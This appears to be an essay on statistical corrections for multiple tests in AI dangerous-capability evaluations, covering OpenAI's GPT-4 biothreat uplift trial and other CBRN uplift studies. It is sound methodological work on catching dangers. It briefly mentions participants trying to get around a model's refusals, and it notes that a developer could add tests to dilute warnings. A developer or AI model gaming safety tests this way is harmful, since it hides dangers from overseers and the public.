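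The conclusions about the original four algorithms changed even though their data did not. In one example, the possible additions produced four different patterns of significant differences, which appeared with 123, 680, 1,197 and 1,876 sets of additional algorithms. Eight algorithms always make 28 pairs, so Bonferroni would have given the same answer every time. Holm's answers vary because it relaxes its significance level after each overwhelming difference, and some additions bring more of these than others.

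Adding comparisons to the original four can only remove significant results among those four. A larger family leaves at least as many hypotheses to go at each step, so the significance levels for the original comparisons can't rise. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants to say that a new algorithm is "not significantly" worse than the best one only has to add enough competitors. A developer that wants a report without warnings could likewise add evaluations.

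They propose dropping the correction and reporting a table of each pair's average difference, wins and losses, and uncorrected p-value. Readers should take the p-value as a description of the data. They add that an honest correction would also have to account for every variant the researchers tried and discarded, which they consider infeasible.

The manipulation is real, but it is possible only if someone chooses the family after seeing the results, and the remedy gives up all control over false alarms to prevent it. A rule that fixes the family in advance also prevents it. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) compares eight systems and reports only the seven comparisons with the base model, but it corrects for all 28 pairs so that the size of the family can't depend on which systems do well. It acknowledges that correcting for the planned comparisons alone would have been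 less strict. For a release suite, the developer can do the equivalent by listing the families before testing.

### When the tests are correlated

Because Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst case, they are stricter than necessary when tests tend to err together. For example, the six overlapping pairs in Mandujano Reyes's simulation had a family-wise error rate of 0.192 without a correction and 0.042 with Bonferroni.

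About four independent tests would produce a rate of 0.192, so the six pairs behaved like roughly four independent tests. At the stricter Bonferroni level they behaved more like five, because extreme errors coincide less often than mild ones. An ideal correction would therefore have tested each pair at a level of about 0.010. Bonferroni's level of 0.0083 was only slightly too strict, even though every pair shares a model with four of the other five.

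The correlation between tests in a release suite depends on what they share. Ten prompt settings on the same 100 questions share nearly all their chance variation, while twelve benchmarks with separate questions share very little unless something about the run, such as an unusually good snapshot, raises every score at once. Even a little correlation would be enough for the cyber result, because its p-value of 0.0044 would count at report level even without Holm if the twelve tests were equivalent to 11.6 or fewer independent ones.

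Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, describe an IBM tool that by default uses Holm's steps with slightly higher levels, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k) rather than α/k when k tests remain. They state that this controls the error rate under any dependence between the tests. Holm's original levels do, but the higher ones require the tests to be independent or to err together in certain ways. The practical risk is small. With twelve tests, the first level is 0.00427 rather than 0.00417, and even if no two false alarms ever coincided, the family-wise error rate would be 5.1%. The gain from using the higher levels is also small, as Holm noted in 1979.

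### Learning the correlation from the data

Resampling methods measure the correlation instead of assuming the worst. The best known is by Westfall and Young. Suppose an uplift trial gives 100 people a model and 100 people none, and all of them attempt the same six tasks. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each task.
2. Shuffle the labels "with model" and "without model" among the 200 people, keeping each person's six results together.
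3. Recalculate all six p-values and write down the smallest.
4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times, and find the level that the smallest p-value reaches or falls below in 5% of the shuffles.
5. Count a task as a warning if its real p-value is at or below that level.

The shuffling breaks any connection between the model and the results, so every small p-value that remains is a false alarm, as *Network-guided search for genetic heterogeneity between gene pairs* explains for a genetic study. But it preserves the connections between tasks, such as a skilled person doing well on several. The level would be near 0.0085 if the six tasks were unrelated, and 0.05 if they always rose and fell together, because six copies of one test need no correction.

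The max-T method is nearly the same, but in step 3 the analyst records the largest test statistic, usually a difference divided by its standard error, instead of the smallest p-value. Either method can work in steps, like Holm. After counting the strongest result as a warning, the analyst takes the maximum over the remaining tests, which lowers the threshold for them. Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, developed a widely used version. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that nearly any one-step correction can work this way. The main condition is that rejecting more hypotheses must never make it harder to reject the rest.

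A benchmark with a fixed threshold has no groups to shuffle, so the analyst can instead draw 100 questions at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and rescore the model in every setting on that draw. The largest deviation from the original scores, in standard errors, then serves as the maximum. *Mind the Cap* (2026) used this approach to compare models' mathematical reasoning across languages. It resampled 250 questions 10,000 times, keeping all the languages, methods and repeated answers for each question together, and then applied Holm to its six main tests.

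That study also found that its resampled p-values were slightly too small in the extreme range where the first Holm level lies, so it multiplied each of them by 1.3, a factor it had specified beforehand. Using too few resamples is another problem because, as *evalci* notes, a resampled p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of resamples. With 199 resamples the minimum is 0.005, so no test in a family of twelve could give a warning.

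The Westfall–Young permutation procedure also has a weaker guarantee than Holm's. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) explain in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* that shuffling by itself controls the error rate only when every null hypothesis is true. If a model is dangerous in some respects, the usual proof also requires the p-values for the harmless respects to have the same joint distribution whether or not the model is dangerous in the others.

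In return, the method can be much more powerful. Meinshausen and colleagues prove that, as the number of tests grows, no other method with a single threshold does better, provided that the tests form small independent blocks and few of the effects are real. If the tests within each block were copies of one another, the analyst would in effect correct for the number of blocks instead of the number of tests. For twelve evaluations in three such blocks, one per danger, the report-level threshold would be 0.017 instead of 0.0042. This is an upper limit on the gain, because a real suite has far too few tests for the theorem to apply and the tests in a block are never copies.

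### Eleven strategies compared

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measured the gain on data that resemble AI evaluations. To choose the defaults for a software package called evalstats, Arawjo simulated pairwise comparisons of 3 to 20 systems on shared questions and tried eleven strategies, including no correction and one that controls a different error rate. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmarks. Power here is the share of trials in which the best system differs significantly from every other. For pass-or-fail scores, the averages were:

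| Strategy | False alarms, simulated | Power, simulated | False alarms, real | Power, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Shaffer's procedure | 2.3% | 22.8% | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| max-T | 3.5% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 12.7% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 3.8% | 14.4% |

Bonferroni and Holm necessarily have the same false-alarm rate. When all the systems are equally good, any rejection is a false alarm, and the two methods always agree on whether to reject anything. Holm has about a point more power because this measure of power requires several rejections at once. If it required only one, the two methods would have equal power.

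Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for samples of 30 questions or more. For smaller samples, where resampling becomes unreliable, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's 1986 refinement of Holm. With ten questions from real benchmarks, Romano–Wolf's false-alarm rate was 7.8%, while Holm's was 0.4%. The case for Romano–Wolf in larger samples is weaker than the recommendation implies. Its false-alarm rate is closer to the permitted 5%, but on average in these results it detects no more than Shaffer's procedure.

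Shaffer's procedure doesn't help with a suite of threshold tests. It is useful for pairwise comparisons, where the hypotheses are logically linked. If A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C, so some combinations of true and false hypotheses are impossible and the analyst can correct for fewer hypotheses. With twelve separate thresholds, a model can be above or below any combination of them, so no combination is impossible and Shaffer's procedure reduces to Holm's. Holm is therefore the sensible default for benchmarks with separate questions, and resampling is worth the extra work mainly when tests share questions or participants.

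An uplift trial uses the same participants across comparisons, but successes may be too rare for resampling. Arawjo advises against using Romano–Wolf on pass-or-fail data when any group has fewer than five cases of the less common outcome, because it can then produce too many false alarms. The virology trial with 153 novices fell below that minimum, since only four people in the AI group completed the core tasks.

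## A real case in which the family decided the result

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports an uplift trial that tested whether GPT-4, the company's most capable model at the time, helped people find information on creating a biological threat. Whether the trial's main finding was significant depended on how many comparisons one counted. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the result no longer matters as evidence about what AI can do, but the same argument about the analysis can arise in any trial that measures more than one outcome.

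### Two groups, five tasks and five metrics

OpenAI recruited 50 experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts got a research version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students got the standard version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its refusals.

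Each participant did five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The tasks tested whether people could find and write down the right information, not whether they could do the laboratory work. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks. They also graded the answers, without knowing who had used GPT-4, scoring accuracy, completeness and innovation from 1 to 10. The other two metrics were how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

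Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. OpenAI found no clear effect on the other three metrics.

OpenAI used one-sided t-tests to check whether one group's average was higher than another's by more than chance would explain. It ran them for every metric, every task and both groups of people, and applied a Bonferroni correction. None of the differences was significant. OpenAI repeated the comparisons with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages, and again found no significant differences. The company concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

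However, according to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy, because it would not have needed to adjust for multiple comparisons.

### One, five, ten or fifty comparisons

OpenAI doesn't say how many comparisons it corrected for, but its description of five metrics, five tasks and two groups of people implies 50. An analyst could have chosen a smaller family, such as the comparisons of accuracy alone.

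The effect of this choice is easiest to see in standardised differences. A standardised difference is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided t-test is significant when the standardised difference d is at least:

d = t × √(2/25)

Here t is the critical value for the chosen significance level, with 48 degrees of freedom (50 people, minus 2 for the two estimated averages). At the 5% level, t is 1.68, so d must be at least 0.47. At the 0.1% level, t is 3.27, so d must be at least 0.92.

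| Family | Comparisons | Level for each | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total accuracy, one group of people | 1 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Total accuracy, both groups | 2 | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy at each stage, one group | 5 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy at each stage, both groups | 10 | 0.005 | 0.76 |
| Every metric, stage and group | 50 | 0.001 | 0.92 |

The largest family therefore requires a difference almost twice as big as a single test does. These thresholds apply to the observed difference, so the trial would still miss a true effect of 0.92 about half the time. Holm's method would not have helped, because no result passed its first step.

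The footnote also replaces single tasks with a total over all five, which is less noisy because a participant's good and bad luck partly cancel out. If scores on one task have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and one person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3 (both figures are invented), the average over five tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. A rise of 0.88 points in that average is a standardised difference of 0.53, which is significant when tested alone. On a typical single task, the same rise is a standardised difference of only 0.35, which isn't significant even without a correction. Something similar may have happened in the trial, in which case removing the correction without also adding up the tasks would have changed little.

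The footnote also omits the p-value and doesn't specify whether "total accuracy" covers the experts, the students or both groups together. It is very unlikely to cover the students alone, because their rise of 0.25 points would be significant only if their average scores had a standard deviation of about half a point, which is very small on a ten-point scale. If "total accuracy" covers only the experts, the standard deviation of their average scores was at most 1.85 points, and the 95% confidence interval for their rise could reach as high as 1.9 points.

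That upper limit matters because "at most a mild uplift" is a claim about how large the effect could be, and such a claim calls for a clearance test with a margin set beforehand. OpenAI ran only warning tests and set no margin. It acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

### The family that fits the claim

Benjamini's definition puts the size of the family somewhere between one and fifty comparisons. The claim was that GPT-4 gives people better access to information about known threats, and either more accurate or more complete answers would have supported it. More innovative answers would have supported a different claim, as OpenAI distinguishes increased access to known threats from increased novelty. Self-rated difficulty is weak evidence either way, since a task can feel easier without the answer getting better.

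Keeping only accuracy and completeness, the two most relevant metrics, leaves 20 comparisons and lowers the required difference from 0.92 to 0.83. The other three metrics added 30 comparisons, which made it harder to trigger a warning on either of these two, just as extra tests do in a release suite.

But OpenAI's summary presented four averages over the stages, one each for experts' accuracy, experts' completeness, students' accuracy and students' completeness. Experts and students also used different versions of GPT-4, and OpenAI concluded separately that the research version may increase experts' access to information about threats. This suggests treating each group as its own family of two averages, with a significance level of 0.025 for each average. The experts' rise in accuracy would then count as a warning if its unstated p-value was 0.025 or less.

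So the case for correcting for 50 comparisons is weak. It would be stronger if any of the 50 could have triggered a response. OpenAI called the evaluation a possible "tripwire", meaning a result that would signal the need for caution and further testing. Other developers call this an alert or a warning sign. But OpenAI didn't say which result would set off the tripwire, and it listed how to set such thresholds in advance as one of the questions it hoped others would help answer. Without a stated trigger, both the company and its critics had to choose the family of comparisons after seeing the data.

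### Was there one obvious test?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, published the best-known criticism. He argued that Bonferroni corrections are for fishing expeditions, in which a researcher tries many unrelated tests without a clear hypothesis and reports whichever one works. This trial, he wrote, was obviously meant from the start to test whether using a language model makes people more accurate, which requires one test and no correction. He thought the company had done the reverse of p-hacking by making a significant result look insignificant, though he assumed this was a mistake.

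Rubin's rule supports Marcus here because a claim about total accuracy depends on a single test. The family of tests was also too large, which is the error to look for when a developer benefits from a non-significant result.

But his argument depends on total accuracy having been the main outcome before anyone saw the data, and nothing in the report shows that it was. OpenAI discusses accuracy first but names no primary outcome and mentions no preregistration. If total completeness had been significant and total accuracy had not, a critic could have argued just as plausibly that the obvious question was whether the model gives people the details they need. Even the question of whether the model makes people more accurate has two answers, because there were two groups of people with different models. Correcting for those two comparisons would raise the smallest significant difference from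 0.47 to 0.57.

Marcus also supported his reading with the high scores. OpenAI had treated a score of at least 8 out of 10 as a rough mark of a worrying answer, and counted how many people reached it on each task. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached it with GPT-4 than without. Marcus compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, which happens 1 time in 32, or about 3%. He wrote that the result is significant by that crude measure.

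The comparison would work if 50 different experts had done each task. In fact the same 50 people did all five. If the 25 with GPT-4 happened to be slightly better researchers than the other 25, all five comparisons would tend to favour GPT-4 together, even if the model were useless. The probability of five out of five therefore depends on how strongly one person's results on different tasks are correlated:

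| Correlation between tasks | Chance that all five favour GPT-4 if it has no effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 17% |

Some correlation is almost certain, because people differ in knowledge, effort and skill at searching. The five-coin result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks and is probably not significant at the 5% level.

A related point holds up somewhat better. Marcus quotes an acquaintance with statistical expertise who noted that 9 out of 10 comparisons went the same way and expected a combined analysis to be "massively significant". If the ten were independent, nine or more would favour GPT-4 by chance about 1% of the time. Experts and students are different people, so only comparisons within each group are correlated. That probability rises to about 5% with a correlation of 0.3 and about 8% with 0.5, so the pattern is suggestive but not massively significant.

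Marcus also pointed to the formulation task, where 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the mark, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. He noted that this could be read as a fourfold increase in the chance of success. But if GPT-4 made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 17% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The data fit anything from a halving of the success rate to a 33-fold increase. Marcus also picked this stage after seeing the results for all five, and multiple-comparison corrections are meant to account for that kind of selection.

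None of this justifies OpenAI's correction. Marcus is right that a non-significant result can't prove the absence of an effect and that 25 people per group is a small sample. He also sensibly recommended repeating the trial with more experts and a single preregistered test, which would need no correction.

### The more expensive mistake

OpenAI knew that its method was poorly suited to the problem. It wrote that most modern statistical practice aims to minimise false positives and prevent p-hacking, but that in evaluations of risk "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives", because they make a tripwire less reliable. The appendix repeats the warning right after reporting the corrected tests.

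It is strange, then, that the corrected result is in the main text and the uncorrected one in a footnote. A missed effect would have reassured the public about a model that did help, whereas a false alarm would have led to caution and another round of testing, and OpenAI was already planning more evaluations. Marcus begins his critique with a Bloomberg report that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk, so the reassuring version was the one that spread. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the uncorrected result, and its critics could not easily have made their case without it.

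Walsh (2024) reviewed the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He describes the correction as the core of the criticism and writes that, without it, the trial would have counted the chatbot as a potential aid to people trying to create biological threats. This goes slightly further than the footnote, which covers only total accuracy. Walsh doesn't take a side on whether the correction was appropriate. He argues that, either way, the trial shouldn't be considered conclusive, nor should a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that found no significant effect of chatbots on the attack plans of 15 small teams. He points out that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants.

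Walsh also criticises the scoring, which gave participants no credit for steps that depended on an earlier one they had missed. Someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about as low as someone who found nothing useful. OpenAI had a reason for this rule, since an attacker who fails at a basic step can't go on to the next. But the rule probably also spreads out the scores, because a good researcher can lose many points through one slip. With a larger spread, the same rise in points is a smaller standardised difference, which is harder to detect whichever family of comparisons is used.

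### One primary outcome

Few later trials used the correction. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven studies of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It lists a Bonferroni correction for only two, OpenAI's trial and its own.

The usual alternative is to name one primary outcome before the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends either this or a composite of several outcomes, using weights that the researchers justify and register beforehand. If OpenAI had registered total accuracy as its primary outcome, the result in the footnote would have been the study's main finding.

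Hong and colleagues took this approach in their laboratory trial with 153 novices. Before the trial started, they registered a single primary outcome, completion of all three core tasks, and planned to test it at the 5% level. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, which required about 75 people in each group. Having a single primary outcome made a correction unnecessary, but only nine people completed all three tasks, so the main result depended on very few successes.

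The secondary outcomes were success on each of four tasks. Hong and colleagues did not correct for these, arguing that each task reflects a distinct laboratory skill and that a correction would be too conservative. That is reasonable for a reader interested in one particular skill. But they single out cell culture in their abstract because the difference was most notable there, so that result belongs in a family with the other three. Among all participants, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, with a p-value of 0.059, which was not significant even before correction. Among regular attenders, the p-value was 0.025, which is no longer significant after correction.

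In the same trial, Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. If the steps were independent coin flips, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 180,000 tries. But the steps aren't independent, because the same people attempted all of them and nobody can complete a late step without the earlier ones. When the researchers modelled how far each person got in each task, they estimated the probability that AI had helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That is moderate evidence of a benefit, much weaker than the coin-flip calculation suggests.

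*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a stricter threshold for new claims about the effects of AI, a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05, because early studies set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse their data. This amounts to a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons, even when there is only one. In a trial the size of OpenAI's, the smallest significant difference would rise from 0.47 to 0.76. Researchers who claim that AI improves teaching should perhaps meet that standard, but it fits tests for dangers less well because developers would miss more warning signs.

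### Pooled results and very small trials

Researchers can also combine many outcomes into one estimate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* did this for 57 novices and eight benchmarks. Overall, access to language models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with the models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This effect would remain significant after a correction for thousands of comparisons, so the choice of family would hardly affect the result.

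The study used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for its many comparisons of how people wrote and behaved. This procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. It is less strict than Bonferroni, which limits the chance of any false finding, and it suits a search for patterns.

But pooling can hide exceptions. On a long virology task, the novices without models scored slightly higher than those with them (0.58 against 0.53), possibly because everyone had received the key scientific paper. The overall estimate doesn't show this, and it could also hide a large rise on one dangerous task.

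Some trials are too small for any of these methods. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with only ten people, half of whom had an OpenAI model as well as the internet. It recommends that future studies focus more on how AI helps people and less on whether a difference is statistically significant. The trial with 153 novices supports this recommendation, because Rodriguez and colleagues read its transcripts and found specific errors in the models' advice that a p-value could not have revealed. But developers can't use such observations to measure how much a model raises the success rate, so they still need larger trials.

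### A trial that kept the correction

Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues describe, was much larger than OpenAI's and had a written rule for what would count as material uplift. Its 527 participants, who had limited scientific training, each wrote plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model, a version Amazon had not yet released.

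The trial had three arms. One planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another planned without the model, and a third planned with it from the start. This design gives two comparisons for every metric, one between people who planned with the model and people who planned without it, and one between the original and revised plans of the same people.

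A metric showed material uplift only if, in both comparisons, the difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction and the increase was at least 10% of the metric's range. A domain exceeded this threshold if at least one metric met both conditions in both comparisons.

Only the "at least one" part needs a correction to limit false alarms. A chemical or biological plan had five graded steps, so a straightforward count gives 29 metrics and 58 comparisons. Dividing alpha by 29 would be enough, and using 58 would make each test twice as strict for no benefit. Gupta and colleagues don't state which number they used.

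Only the radiological domain exceeded the threshold. Amazon then trained the model further on the problem, updated its content filters and repeated the test. The new version stayed below the threshold. A test with a strict correction can therefore still produce a warning when the sample and effect are large enough.

The requirement that both comparisons succeed is harder to assess, but one clear advantage is that it prevents a false alarm from extra time alone. People who revised their plans had both the model and four more hours to work, and no group revised its plans without the model. Better plans on the second day could therefore be due to the extra time. The comparison between separate groups doesn't have this problem.

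But the rule can also miss real help. A model might be useful for starting a plan and useless for improving one, and an attacker would need only one kind of help. Gupta and colleagues found that in at least one domain the two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions. In the chemical domain, the model was associated with better revisions of the practical, non-scientific parts of the plans, but this was not enough for a warning.

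The 10% minimum has a similar drawback. OpenAI used a scale from 1 to 10, so 10% of the range is 0.9 points. The experts' rise of 0.88 points would have fallen just short, whichever family of comparisons OpenAI had chosen.

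## Count the lost power and weigh the two mistakes

A developer can work out before testing how often a correction will hide a real danger. Take a benchmark of 200 questions with a warning threshold of 50%, and a model whose true score is 60%. The power of the test, meaning its chance of giving a warning for this model, is approximately:

power = Φ( (√n × (p₁ − p₀) − z × √(p₀(1 − p₀))) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)) )

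Here n is the number of questions, p₀ is the threshold and p₁ is the true score. Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution (the bell curve) that lies below x standard deviations. The correction affects only z, the number of standard deviations above which a share α of the curve lies. When α is 5%, z is 1.645, the top of the fraction is 1.414 − 0.822 and the bottom is 0.490. This gives Φ(1.21), or 89%.

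Solving the formula for n gives the number of questions needed for a chosen power:

n = ( (z × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z′ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) )²

The value of z′ depends on the power the developer wants. It is 1.21 for 89% and 1.645 for 95%.

| Bonferroni correction | Level | Power with 200 questions | Questions for 89% power | Questions for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 89% | 200 | 266 |
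| 12 tests | 0.0042 | 58% | 365 | 452 |
| 50 tests | 0.001 | 39% | 457 | 553 |

Correcting for twelve tests raises the chance of missing this model from 11% to 42%. Keeping that chance at 11% would take 83% more questions. The first few tests in a family account for most of the added questions, and correcting for fifty tests takes only 25% more questions than correcting for twelve.

The formula slightly overstates the power because it ignores that scores are whole numbers of questions. With whole-number scores, the three rows require 113, 120 and 123 correct answers, and the power is 86%, 53% and 36%.

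Smaller differences are harder to detect. If the model's true score were 55%, reaching 89% power would take about 810 questions without a correction and 1,475 with a correction for twelve tests. Clustered questions also reduce power. The usual adjustment, which Kaur applies to safety benchmarks, divides the number of questions by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of questions in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 200 questions give the same power as 105 independent ones. Power is then 66% without a correction and 27% with a correction for twelve tests.

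Many public safety benchmarks have low power even before a correction. Kaur calculated the power of eight of them to detect a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% in an old model to 0.5% in a new one. Power ranged from 15% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench had 23% power, which would fall to about 4% with a correction for twelve tests. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each model, or about 7,200 with the same correction.

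These figures concern how often models give harmful answers, not what they can do. Kaur also assumed the same harm rates for every benchmark, so the differences in power reflect only the number of prompts. XSTest doesn't measure harmful answers, because its 250 prompts are safe and test whether a model refuses too often.

### Trials with people can't grow as easily

A developer can often write another 165 questions, but adding people to a trial is much harder. Suppose the virology trial, with about 75 novices per group, had 80% power to detect the effect its researchers expected. Keeping that power after a correction for twelve comparisons would take about 131 people per group and raise the cost from $1.9 million to about $3.3 million. Large trials can also take months to plan, run and analyse, while frontier models advance from week to week, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out.

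Most published trials are far smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks, including two of Anthropic's that had only eight and ten people per group. With ten per group, a trial would detect a difference of one standard deviation about 69% of the time without a correction and about 27% with a correction for twelve comparisons.

Four of the nine give no sample size. In one of these, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as the control group on plans for acquiring biological weapons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without the sample size, an outsider can't tell whether the model helped very little or the trial was too small.

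Vaccaro and colleagues want to put avoiding missed dangers ahead of avoiding false alarms, the reverse of the usual priorities in behavioural science, because a missed danger can do more harm. OpenAI has made the same point about harm. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power at an alpha of 5%, and lenient corrections for multiple comparisons. They also want researchers to report corrected and uncorrected p-values, effect sizes and confidence intervals.

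The number of people a trial needs to meet the 95% standard depends on the size of the effect it has to detect. If 6.6% of the control group succeeded, as in the virology trial, detecting the fivefold increase used as an example would take about 53 people per group, or 83 with a correction for twelve comparisons. Detecting a doubling would take about 530 per group, or 820 with the correction. A developer could therefore meet the standard with a small trial by declaring that only very large effects matter.

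They also suggest predicting the results of human trials from benchmark scores, and running a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crosses a threshold. That would save time, but the predictions have to be based on earlier trials, and there are still few.

### Put a price on each mistake

An alpha of 5% is a convention, and statisticians have long argued for choosing alpha case by case. Lakens (2019) quotes Jerzy Neyman, a founder of hypothesis testing, who wrote in 1957 that alpha should depend on circumstances that vary between problems. Greenland, in *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking* (2021), rejects both the view that corrections are always wrong and the view that almost every analysis needs one.

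One way to choose alpha is to minimise the combined error. *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* finds the alpha that gives the lowest average of the two error rates, weighted by how probable each hypothesis is. *Optimal alpha reduces error rates in gene expression studies* includes how serious each mistake is relative to the other. *Justify Your Alpha* also suggests balancing the two error rates as an option, and *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* (Lakens and Maier, 2025) describes free software that does either calculation.

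For a warning test, let π be the prior probability, before the test, that the model is dangerous. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. Then:

expected cost = (1 − π) × α × F + π × (1 − power) × M

On the 200-question benchmark, suppose a harmless model has a true score of 50% and a dangerous one has 60%. Skipping the correction for twelve tests adds 4.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate and 31 points to the power. It is therefore the cheaper choice when:

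M/F > (1 − π)/π × 0.046/0.31

The last fraction is about 0.15. The break-even ratios, which show how many false alarms a miss must be worth before no correction is the better choice, are:

| Prior probability of danger | Against a 12-test correction | Against a 50-test correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 15 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 148 | 100 |

At a prior of 10%, a developer should skip the twelve-test correction if it considers a miss even slightly worse than a false alarm. At 1%, a miss has to be about 15 times as bad. (Counting whole questions lowers these two figures to about 1 and 11.)

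A developer doesn't have to choose between only these two levels, because the same reasoning gives the best one. Each additional correct answer makes a true score of 60% one and a half times as likely relative to 50%, and at 110 correct answers the two are about equally likely. The developer should warn once the evidence for 60% outweighs (1 − π)F/(πM):

| Prior | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Warn at | False-alarm rate | Chance of a miss |
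|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 116 | 1.4% | 26% |
| 10% | 10 | 110 | 9% | 7% |
| 10% | 100 | 105 | 26% | 1% |
| 1% | 1 | 122 | 0.1% | 58% |
| 1% | 10 | 116 | 1.4% | 26% |
| 1% | 100 | 111 | 7% | 9% |

The twelve-test correction sets the warning threshold at 120 correct answers. At a prior of 10%, that threshold is the best choice only if a miss is about a fifth as bad as a false alarm, a position no developer would state publicly. At a prior of 1%, it is the best choice if a miss is about twice as bad. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend making both error rates 5%, which corresponds to treating a miss as about 9 times as bad as a false alarm at a prior of 10% and 99 times as bad at 1%.

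Kaur applies the same rule to test runs with no harmful answers. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the developer starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, the run has to reduce those odds by a factor of 100. Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. The developer then needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it needs about 92,000.

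All these numbers depend on guesses. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* suggests basing the prior on knowledge of the subject or on results from similar studies. For a model, the obvious place to start is its predecessor's score. After Mythos 5.1 crossed six of Anthropic's seven lines, a prior of 1% for its successor on the same tests would be far too low.

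The harm from a miss is harder to estimate, because a miss may not lead to an attack. Other tests may catch the danger, safeguards may stop the attacker, and most people with access to a dangerous model will never try to misuse it. If an attack would do a million times as much harm as a false alarm, and one miss in ten thousand led to an attack, a miss would on average do as much harm as 100 false alarms. A developer has a reason to underestimate this ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false alarm, because it bears most of the harm from false alarms itself, while other people would bear most of the harm from a miss. It should therefore publish the ratio it uses, so that readers who disagree can see whether their own figure would change the decision. Often it won't, since at a prior of 1% any ratio above 15 favours no correction over the twelve-test correction.

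The two-score model is also a simplification. A harmless model may score well below 50%. At 45%, it would reach the uncorrected warning level of 113 less than once in a thousand tests, so a correction would prevent almost no false alarms. A dangerous model may score 53% instead of 60%, and this benchmark would usually miss it with or without the correction.

### Why the number of tests drops out

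Now suppose the developer runs m tests for separate dangers, and the costs simply add up. Its total expected cost is:

Σ [ (1 − πᵢ) × αᵢ × Fᵢ + πᵢ × (1 − powerᵢ) × Mᵢ ]

Each αᵢ appears in only one term of the sum, so the developer can minimise each term separately. The best alpha for a hacking test depends on the prior, the costs and the power of that test, and m appears nowhere. The tests don't have to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values however the parts are related. (If the tests are related, the result of one may still change the prior for another.)

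Twelve tests produce more false alarms than one, but they also give the developer twelve chances to catch a danger. A developer willing to risk a false alarm for one such chance should be willing to take that risk twelve times for twelve chances. If it adds tests for improbable dangers, it should set stricter significance levels for those tests because of their low priors, but it has no reason to make the original tests stricter.

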